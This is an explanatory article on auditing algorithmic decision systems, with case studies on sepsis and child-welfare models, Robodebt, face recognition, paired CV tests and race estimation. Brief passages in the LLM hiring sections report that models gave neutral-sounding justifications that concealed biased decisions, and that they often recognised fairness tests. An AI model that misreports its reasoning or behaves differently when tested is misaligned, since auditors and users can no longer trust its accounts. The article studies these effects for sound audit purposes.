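The developers' headline result was an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUC measures how well a model ranks people. Here, it is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child who entered a separation programme than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

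The detection rate, by contrast, depends on the threshold the agency sets. It is the share of children entering separation programmes whom the model had flagged, or one minus the false negative rate. At the alert threshold it was 73%, so the model missed about one in four.

Both figures can be right because a child can rank high without reaching the top 5% that trigger an alert. A child at the 90th percentile, for example, outranks most others and so barely lowers the AUC, but triggers no alert. For both figures to hold, the children the model missed must on average have outranked roughly 80% to 90% of the children who stayed with their families. Those high ranks raise the AUC, even though caseworkers receive no alert about these children.

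The false alarms are less reassuring still. About three children in 1,000 entered a separation programme. Applying that rate and the 73% to an imaginary 100,000 children gives the following table:

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| **Not flagged** | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| **Total** | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged children would enter a programme. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of the event inflated the AUC. Rarity alone does not do this, because the AUC compares pairs of children, one who enters a programme and one who does not, though a large number of children at obviously low risk can push it up. The more serious weakness is that the AUC does not reflect how rare the event is. If 30% of children entered a programme instead of 0.3%, a model with the same error rates would have the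 same AUC, but about 87% of its flags would be correct.

Some of the 4,781 may well need help, because the label records what the agency did, not what happened to the child. For the same reason, the 73% does not measure the share of endangered children the system finds, which is unknown.

The audit also found that the developers had left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information when they trained and tested the model. The system still scores these children every month, although neither the 0.94 nor the 73% applies to them.

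### Epic's sepsis model

The most common test of whether a model stays accurate in use is external validation, in which independent researchers run the finished model on data from patients its developers didn't include. Epic Systems, whose medical record software is used by more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early.

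Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified 2,552 sepsis cases using public health surveillance criteria or diagnostic codes supported by clinical signs. They then checked whether the model's score had reached 6, an alert threshold, before the sepsis began.

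The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total. Only about 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. The model was also little help to doctors who were already looking for sepsis, as it identified only 183 patients with the condition who had not received timely antibiotics.

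Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills, which vary with local billing habits. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that label by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team discarded scores from after the clinician had acted, when a warning comes too late to be useful.

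Epic's figure was correct for its own definition of a case, and Singh did not accuse the company of miscalculating. A hospital could have discovered the problem by asking how Epic had defined a case. The Michigan result comes from a single health system, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's result, good or bad.

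An auditor who compared this model's error rates by race or sex could easily have found nothing wrong. If the model had missed 67% of cases in every group, its false negative rates would have been equal.

### The revised model in four health systems

Epic released a second version in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. The new version also lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic began work on the revision in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study cannot have been the only reason for it.

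The February 2026 audit *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) tested the revised model in routine use during 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the two could be compared directly on the same patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

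| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| **Share of flagged visits with sepsis** | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site, but at least 74% of the visits it flagged were false alarms. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss far too many patients. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

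In this audit, the researchers compared groups and found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they expected from differing rates of sepsis. This does not excuse the false alarms, which burden nurses and doctors whichever patients they concern.

The new label has a weakness too. Under Sepsis-3, researchers infer a suspected infection from a clinician's orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help create the case it predicted. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives, which is what a hospital deciding whether to keep the model would most want to know.

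In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the revised model and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

### When the population changes

A model that passes a local test can still get worse later. One cause is drift, a change after launch in the people the system scores, their behaviour or how often the outcome occurs. Vendors also change the software, but drift can happen without any such change. Amsterdam's welfare model had unrepresentative training data from the start, and drift can gradually make a well-matched model's training data unrepresentative too.

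The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million patients a year for their risk of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the system's original formula, trained on 2016 data, to each year's patients up to 2020 and treated the 10% with the highest scores as flagged.

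The model's performance barely changed between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, the share of flagged veterans who died or were hospitalized had dropped from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the model produced an estimated 18,288 more false positives. Most of the changes in its inputs came with the pandemic, when, for instance, veterans made fewer office visits and used telehealth more.

The counts by year suggest that most of the decline has a simpler explanation, which is that bad outcomes became rarer. In both 2016 and 2020, the model flagged about 48% of the veterans who had a bad outcome. But only 3.0% of veterans had one in 2020, compared with 3.8% in 2016, and the model was still set to flag 10% of veterans, so a larger share of its flags had to be wrong. An organisation that noticed only the falling success rate might retrain the model when it mainly needed to flag fewer people.

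What the label measures may also have changed. If sick veterans avoided hospitals during the pandemic, the absence of a hospital stay was a less reliable sign that a veteran had not needed care than it had been in 2016, and some of the new false positives were people who needed care and did not get it. Kolla and colleagues' figures do not separate these cases from real mistakes.

Rechecking the AUC does not reliably reveal drift. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites research in which models that predicted kidney injury kept ranking patients well while calibration steadily worsened. An auditor needs to recalculate the base rate, error counts and calibration periodically, and compare current inputs with those in the training data.

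A system can also change the behaviour it measures. Claimants may learn which answers lead to a check. In the Latin American child-welfare system, children were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had been through the protection agency. Some of that difference may reflect real danger, but each new intervention also raises relatives' scores. Closer attention to them may then lead to further interventions, which would appear to confirm the model's predictions.

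### Robodebt, a rule that needed no machine learning

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010. For a very large number of people, it took annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the results with the income each person had reported while claiming. If the average was higher, the department calculated a debt.

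Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't show. Suppose a woman claims benefits from July to December while she looks for work, and correctly reports no income. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned $26,000. Averaged over the year, this is $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150 (an invented rule). She then appears to have been overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a total debt of $5,525, when she actually owes nothing.

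Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings all year. This assumption suits people without standard full-time jobs poorly, especially students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the department had used averaging before, but relatively rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt by finding records of income from years earlier. If they could not, the department pursued the money, so the sums it recovered do not show that the debts were real.

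Over four and a half years, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel every debt based on averaging.

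The inquiry, a Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor consistent with the Social Security Act. An audit for discrimination might have missed this entirely, since a false debt is equally false for a man and a woman. Several cheap checks would have exposed it:

- **Read the law.** An auditor could have compared the formula with the statute before anyone built the system. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice on the point attached.
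- **Recalculate a random sample.** Staff could have taken a few hundred past claims, obtained payslips and worked out the true entitlement for each fortnight. Comparing these with the averaged debts would have given the false discovery rate directly.
- **Try awkward cases.** A student with a summer job, or the woman in the example, would have revealed the fault in minutes.
- **Ask the staff.** The Commission wants the agency to consult frontline workers when it designs a programme and to have managers respond to what they report.
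- **Track appeals.** Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging while the scheme was running. The Commission recommends a system for bringing significant decisions to senior officials and a public record of them.
- **Test the forecast savings.** The Commission criticised the unreality of the savings that officials had projected. It now wants them to document their assumptions and data sources so that the finance department can examine them.

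The only statistical skill these checks require is drawing a random sample, and several would have worked before the first letter went out. The Commission also recommended that the government publish its business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and that it consider creating a body with power to audit automated decisions. The government agreed to consider such a body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

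## Testing a system from outside

Most of the checks that would have exposed Robodebt needed past claims, payslips or the cooperation of staff, which outsiders can rarely get. Outsiders can still learn a lot by recording what a system does to people, or by sending it their own inputs and comparing the outputs.

### Five designs

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) sets out five ways to test a system from outside. The paper is mainly about websites, but an early example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents noticed that it often listed American's own flights first, even when these were longer and more expensive. The company's president told Congress that this was why the company had built the system. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone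 who asked.

A code audit depends on that kind of disclosure. Reading the code can show which facts a system uses and how it weighs them, but it seldom shows who will lose out, because that also depends on the data. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. Companies usually treat code as a trade secret, and publishing all of it can help people cheat the system, which is why Reddit withheld part of it. One compromise is to give the code to independent experts who keep it confidential.

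In a user survey, researchers ask people what a system did to them, or collect the results it gave them. This can reveal that one group fares worse in real use, but it is poor evidence of the cause because the people differ in many ways. The sample also needs enough people from each group, and memory is unreliable. Software that saves the results automatically reduces the reliance on memory, though people may not want to share anything about their health or money.

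Scraping means writing a program that sends a site many requests and saves the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to find that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 micro-genres. It works for public information such as prices, job advertisements and search rankings, but not for a benefits agency's decisions. Like a survey, it leaves causes uncertain unless the researcher also varies something at random.

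Simulated users, or "sock puppets", are programs that pose as people who differ in one chosen respect. Because the researcher controls that difference, the test can show that the difference caused a different outcome. But sock puppets put false data into the system, and most sites forbid automated accounts. Sandvig and colleagues therefore preferred real people, either recruited volunteers or paid testers, who follow a script as they use the site. Using real people costs more, and testers who pretend to be somebody else still supply false data.

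The main legal worry in 2014 was the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A lawyer had advised one of the paper's authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Courts have since read the Act more narrowly. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a federal court held that breaking a site's terms of service to test for discrimination was not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also adopted a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A company can still close auditors' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Auditors should not send invented claims to a benefits agency, because that could be fraud whatever the motive.

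### The paired test

Civil rights groups developed the paired test for flats and jobs, and it is the usual way to use simulated users or volunteers. For software that screens CVs, it works like this:

1. The auditor writes a realistic application that the software might either accept or reject. If every application succeeds, no difference can appear.
2. The auditor makes two versions that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result.
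3. Chance determines the rest, including which name from the list goes on which CV and which version goes in first.
4. The auditor records both outcomes and counts the pairs in which they differ.
5. A statistical test shows whether those differences favour one group more often than luck would explain.

Random assignment matters most when the two applications cannot be identical. An employer would notice two copies of one CV, so testers send two comparable CVs and assign the names by coin toss. Otherwise one group might keep getting the better CV. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe nearly making this mistake in one part of their test of language models. Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale when the researchers reworded the instructions. But the groups had received different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers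 compared matching ones.

Only pairs with different outcomes carry information about the gap. Suppose only the white-named version succeeds in b pairs and only the Black-named version in c pairs. If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would arise by luck only about one time in 20.

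Paired tests of employers deceive people and waste some of their time, and asking for consent would spoil the results. Courts have still accepted the classic studies as legal, according to Urman et al. (2024), and researchers justify the deception by the importance of finding discrimination. That justification has limits. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent invented complaints of food poisoning to New York restaurants, and the owners of two dozen of them sued.

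### How many pairs are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a gap of three percentage points, such as between success rates of 50% and 47%. Each pair scores +1 if only the white-named version succeeds, −1 if only the Black-named version does, and 0 if the outcomes match. The average score is the observed gap. Chance typically moves that average by about √(d ÷ n), where d is the share of pairs with different outcomes and n is the number of pairs.

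For an 80% chance of finding a real gap g at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 times as large as that typical error. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) Rearranging gives

n = 2.8² × d ÷ g²

The auditor can estimate d from a small trial or an earlier study. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports paired tests on 14 language models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, outcomes differed in 5.8% of pairs. With that figure, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0009, or about 505 pairs, of which about 29 would have different outcomes. If 22 favoured the white-named version and seven the Black-named one, the gap would be 15 ÷ 505, or 3.0 points, and χ² would be 14² ÷ 29, or 6.8, which is significant.

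A less consistent system needs a larger test. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, outcomes differed in about 15% of pairs, so an auditor would need about 1,320 pairs to detect a 3-point gap. Halving the gap to 1.5 points quadruples the number of pairs. Pairing still requires fewer applications than sending unrelated ones. With success rates near 50%, an auditor using unrelated applications would need about 4,350 from each group to detect the 3-point gap.

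The formula assumes the pairs are independent. Five hundred pairs built from the same ten CVs provide much less information than 500 pairs built from different CVs, because a quirk in one CV would affect 50 results. Gao and colleagues used each job advertisement four times, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole advertisements instead of single pairs.

### Gender Shades

An outsider can also give a system inputs whose correct answers are known and count its mistakes. The classic example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies people in photos as male or female.

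Existing collections of test photos consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It has 1,270 photos of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces into lighter and darker using dermatologists' six-point scale for skin type, and labelled each as male or female. They then submitted the photos to commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows how often each product got the sex wrong.

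| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| **Face++** | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

This was hard to see in the overall error rates, which were between 6% and 12%. Comparing results by skin type alone would not have located the problem either. Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men, so nearly all of its errors on darker faces were on women.

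According to *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024), none of the three companies disputed the findings, and later versions of their products did much better. But the test covered only inputs and outputs, not what customers did with the software. Critics of policing objected that more accurate face recognition could still direct more police towards minority neighbourhoods. The products guessed people's sex rather than identifying them, so the table does not show the risk of a false match.

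### Face recognition used by the police

When police use face recognition to search for a suspect, the software compares a photo with a database and returns faces whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A false match is the error that matters most to an innocent person. The usual measure is the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match.

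The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition algorithm that UK police forces use to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one of the settings tested, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, a far larger gap than any found in the comparisons of hiring or benefits software.

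Discussions of other systems have since cited the 9.9% figure. *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a post by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, cites it in connection with a Metropolitan Police trial of the technology on officers' phones. An error rate is specific to an algorithm, threshold and database, so the system on the phones needs its own test.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the facial recognition algorithm used for searches after an incident was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Its inspection did not include a new measurement of this bias. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* coverage, inspectors also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed corroboration, and that some users had uploaded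 blurred photos or photos of several people. A laboratory test would detect the algorithm's bias but not these mistakes by its users.

The US standards agency, NIST, tests many vendors' face recognition algorithms. Its latest results show persistent differences between demographic groups, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). Those results come from comparing two photos, as at a passport gate, so they are weaker evidence about searches of a large police database.

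### Language models that screen CVs

Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, are easy to test with pairs of CVs because anyone can buy access and submit thousands. Some early results looked like familiar prejudice. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan found that three models that match CVs to jobs favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%.

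In newer tests, the group favoured varies by model. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to offer a phone interview to fictitious candidates for real US jobs, using 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women. For comparison, when economists sent 83,000 invented applications to large US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 points.

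Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed little bias in simple tests. When the researchers added a real company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not prevent this, and the models gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning.

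Two tests from autumn 2026 found no clear preference for any group. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients to five recent models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that names and stated identity had no significant effect on the scores GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs.

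In other recent tests, models still favoured men or white names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the male versions estimates 1% to 3% higher. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model leaned towards stereotypically white names, but also towards female ones, in trials that the paper calls contrived.

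### Why the results disagree

Results differ partly because studies tested different model versions. In Gao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and favoured neither group in 2026. A finding about one version therefore goes out of date quickly. Changes in training are a plausible cause, but the test did not examine them.

The task matters too. A DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.1 points when Gao and colleagues asked about interviews, while the DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' test gave men higher salaries. The tests may have used different versions, but they also asked different questions, and a model can favour women for interviews and still give them lower salaries.

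The salary test also changed how it described candidates, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. Its headline figure therefore measures the response to a stereotyped CV, not to a name alone. Keita and colleagues separated these signals in a smaller experiment on 300 CVs. The male name, title and pronouns raised estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The male-typed descriptions raised estimates in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

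Realism is harder to assess. In Vohra and Ravikiran's simplest ranking test, the models saw one application under four names and ranked all the candidates equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They may have tied the candidates because they recognised the test, although they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers then disguised the test by mixing candidates of different quality. The models mentioned unprompted that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and still showed no significant preference. Recognising the test is therefore unlikely to fully explain the null result. But these prompts lacked the company details that produced the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Running the same current models under both sets of conditions would show whether newer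 training or plainer prompts explain the different results.

The signal used to indicate race can also change an audit's result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models for medical, salary and legal advice while indicating the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Three lists of names had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other signals at only about 0.49. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable ones with others. If this holds for hiring, relying only on names affects an audit's result more than the choice of which list of names to use.

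Finally, some apparent effects of names are just noise. Ul Haq and colleagues scored the same unaltered CVs seven times. On average, a rerun dropped 30% of GPT-6 Luna's usual top-five candidates and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a name or stated identity displaced 25% to 50% of Luna's and 4% to 15% of Sol's, so it mostly changed the shortlists no more than a rerun did. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that when models rank CVs, edits unrelated to identity can affect the results as much as names do.

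An auditor who ran each CV only once could mistake this instability for discrimination. The instability is also a problem in itself, because a candidate may miss an interview for no reason. Group averages can hide it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million CV summaries and found that changing the name altered how some summaries praised a candidate, but did not consistently help any group. When another model judged the summaries, these differences led to different hiring decisions.

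Together, the tests no longer support the general claim that language models prefer white men, but they do not show that the models are fair, because a gap may reappear with a different instruction. An employer that wants to know whether its software discriminates has to test that software with its own instructions and job descriptions.

### What a name signals

A name can suggest a person's age, income, education or nationality as well as their race and sex. If the Black names a tester uses are more common in poor families than the white names, a gap in results may partly reflect class. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their design cannot separate race from class.

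One reply is that the applicant suffers either way. If software marks people down because it associates their names with poverty, and most of those people are Black, Black applicants bear most of the burden. This reply is strong when the complaint is disparate impact but weaker when it is disparate treatment, where the reason for the decision matters.

Researchers can also signal race without a name. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni network to anonymous CVs, from either a historically Black institution such as Howard University or a mostly white one such as Georgetown, and the models again showed bias. Because the colleges also differ in prestige, the researchers then identified patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked race in an unrelated set of examples, and neutralised them. The gap shrank considerably, which suggests the models had not been responding only to prestige.

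Name tests are harder to defend against the objection that names also signal age. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* found that models also favoured popular names and names associated with older people. If the Black names in a test are rarer than the white names, or more typical of younger people, part of the racial gap may be due to age or familiarity. Matching the names on birth year and popularity would help, but this is difficult because the names that signal race most clearly are often uncommon.

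### From an artificial test to real use

The language-model tests above used the researchers' own instructions and no real vacancy. An employer's system adds a vendor's software, a cut-off, real competitors and a recruiter who reads the shortlist. When Karvonen and Marks made their test more realistic, the results changed so much that they strengthen the objection that such tests may not reflect an employer's system, since no single set of invented conditions can represent every employer.

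A better approach is to send paired applications through a live system. Detecting a three-point gap would still take at least 500 pairs if the system were as consistent as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an employer might well notice 1,000 suspiciously similar applicants. Spreading them across many employers avoids that problem, but the result then describes the group rather than any one employer. This remains the most serious weakness of testing from outside, and usually only cooperation from the employer or vendor can fully fix it.

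Even a perfectly realistic paired test misses some discrimination, because it holds everything except the signal equal. Amazon's abandoned hiring model marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities, such as coaching a women's football team. Changing only the name on a CV would not have revealed this. A paired test would also have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. Two patients with identical insurance claims received identical scores whatever their race, and only the hospital's records could show that the Black patients were sicker.

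## What an auditor needs to see, and how long a result lasts

Each kind of evidence, from a system's outputs to interviews with its staff, answers some questions and leaves others open.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs only** | Does changing the name on a CV change the result? | How often is the system wrong about real applicants? |
| **Decision records with outcomes** | Does the system flag honest minority claimants more often than other honest claimants? | Which input or rule produces the gap? |
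| **The model and its code** | Which facts raise a person's score? | What do caseworkers do with the score? |
| **Documents and staff** | Why did the developers choose this label? | How large is the gap between groups? |

The first row is black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its code, data or internal workings.

An auditor can have any of these without the others. ProPublica learned more about unequal error rates from COMPAS scores and later criminal charges than someone could from a vendor's complete code without decision records. Documents and staff can also contradict each other. Accounts of how Toeslagen selected applications conflicted, and only the decision records could show which was right.

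### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. They also need white-box access to its internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to its documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

They argue that a system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. Auditors also cannot test one component, such as a filter, separately from the rest. Varying the inputs to explain a decision often misidentifies the cause, and a language model's own explanation may not match how it reached its answer. They also argue that finding a failure gives little indication of how to fix it.

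Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect conversations in which the chatbot does not pander. An auditor with white-box access can try to detect a user's politics from the model's internal activity. Failure would be stronger evidence that the model does not respond to users' politics. Karvonen and Marks used a related technique in hiring, finding and neutralising the internal patterns that tracked race.

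*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says its main strength is that the results come from the actual system rather than a description of it. Outside tests such as *Gender Shades* have found serious problems this way. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, note that early outside audits sometimes led to changes in systems already in use, but the 35 practitioners they interviewed reported difficulty getting good data.

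Casper and colleagues write mostly about general-purpose AI models and failures that may be rare. Discrimination, by contrast, is usually a difference in averages, which a well-designed outside test can detect. Black-box access is therefore often enough to show that a decision system has a problem, but not enough to show that it has none. An operator might also show an auditor behaviour that isn't typical of how the system treats people in ordinary use.

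For many decision systems, records are more useful to an auditor than the model's internal workings. The Michigan sepsis study needed patient records and the scores from Epic's model, but not an explanation of how the model worked. An auditor who can get only one thing beyond the system's outputs should usually ask for records of its decisions and what happened afterward, for both flagged and unflagged people.

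### When nobody recorded the group

Decision records often leave out which group each person belongs to. The most direct remedy is to ask them, but people can usually decline, as many did at pymetrics and the DWP. If people who fear discrimination are less likely to answer, the remaining sample may be misleading.

The law sometimes prevents companies from collecting the data an audit needs. US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for credit other than mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. US regulators have therefore estimated race from names and addresses, notably in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. Critics questioned whether such estimates could support a case with large legal and financial consequences.

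The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race given surname and area) is proportional to P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area is home to three in every 10,000 Black people in the country and one in every 10,000 white people. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the area gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people. Someone with that surname who lives there therefore has a 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67%, chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives who share a surname often live near one another.

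### How wrong labels distort a gap

Suppose an agency's model flags 60 of 200 minority claimants and 80 of 800 other claimants. The auditor does not know each claimant's group and has to estimate it. The estimate misclassifies 50 minority claimants and 50 of the others, so it is right for 90% of claimants.

| | Flagged in minority | Flagged among others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True groups** | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 points |
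| **Mistakes unrelated to flagging** | 50 of 200 (25%) | 90 of 800 (11.25%) | 13.75 points |
| **Mistakes related to address** | 70 of 200 (35%) | 70 of 800 (8.75%) | 26.25 points |

In the second row, the model flags the misplaced people at their own group's usual rate, which means 15 of the 50 minority claimants and five of the 50 others. Each estimated group contains both minority claimants and others, so the gap between the two groups' flag rates looks smaller than it is.

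In the last row, the model flags more people in poor neighbourhoods, where most of the minority live. The estimate tends to count non-minority claimants who live there as minority, and the model flags 15 of them. It also tends to count minority claimants who live elsewhere as non-minority, and the model flags five of those. The estimated groups now partly represent poor and rich neighbourhoods, so the gap looks larger than it is.

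Xin and colleagues found both effects in real data. They matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race was on the electoral register, with the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Estimating race from first name, surname and address labelled 32% of Black voters as white. Mixing the groups in this way would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the estimated gap was $3.42 because the mistakes were related to neighbourhood. After controlling for age, sex and local economic conditions, the estimate still overstated the gap, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 by self-report.

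Those premiums were local averages, so the outcome and the estimated race both depended heavily on address. The distortion may be smaller where prices vary more between neighbours.

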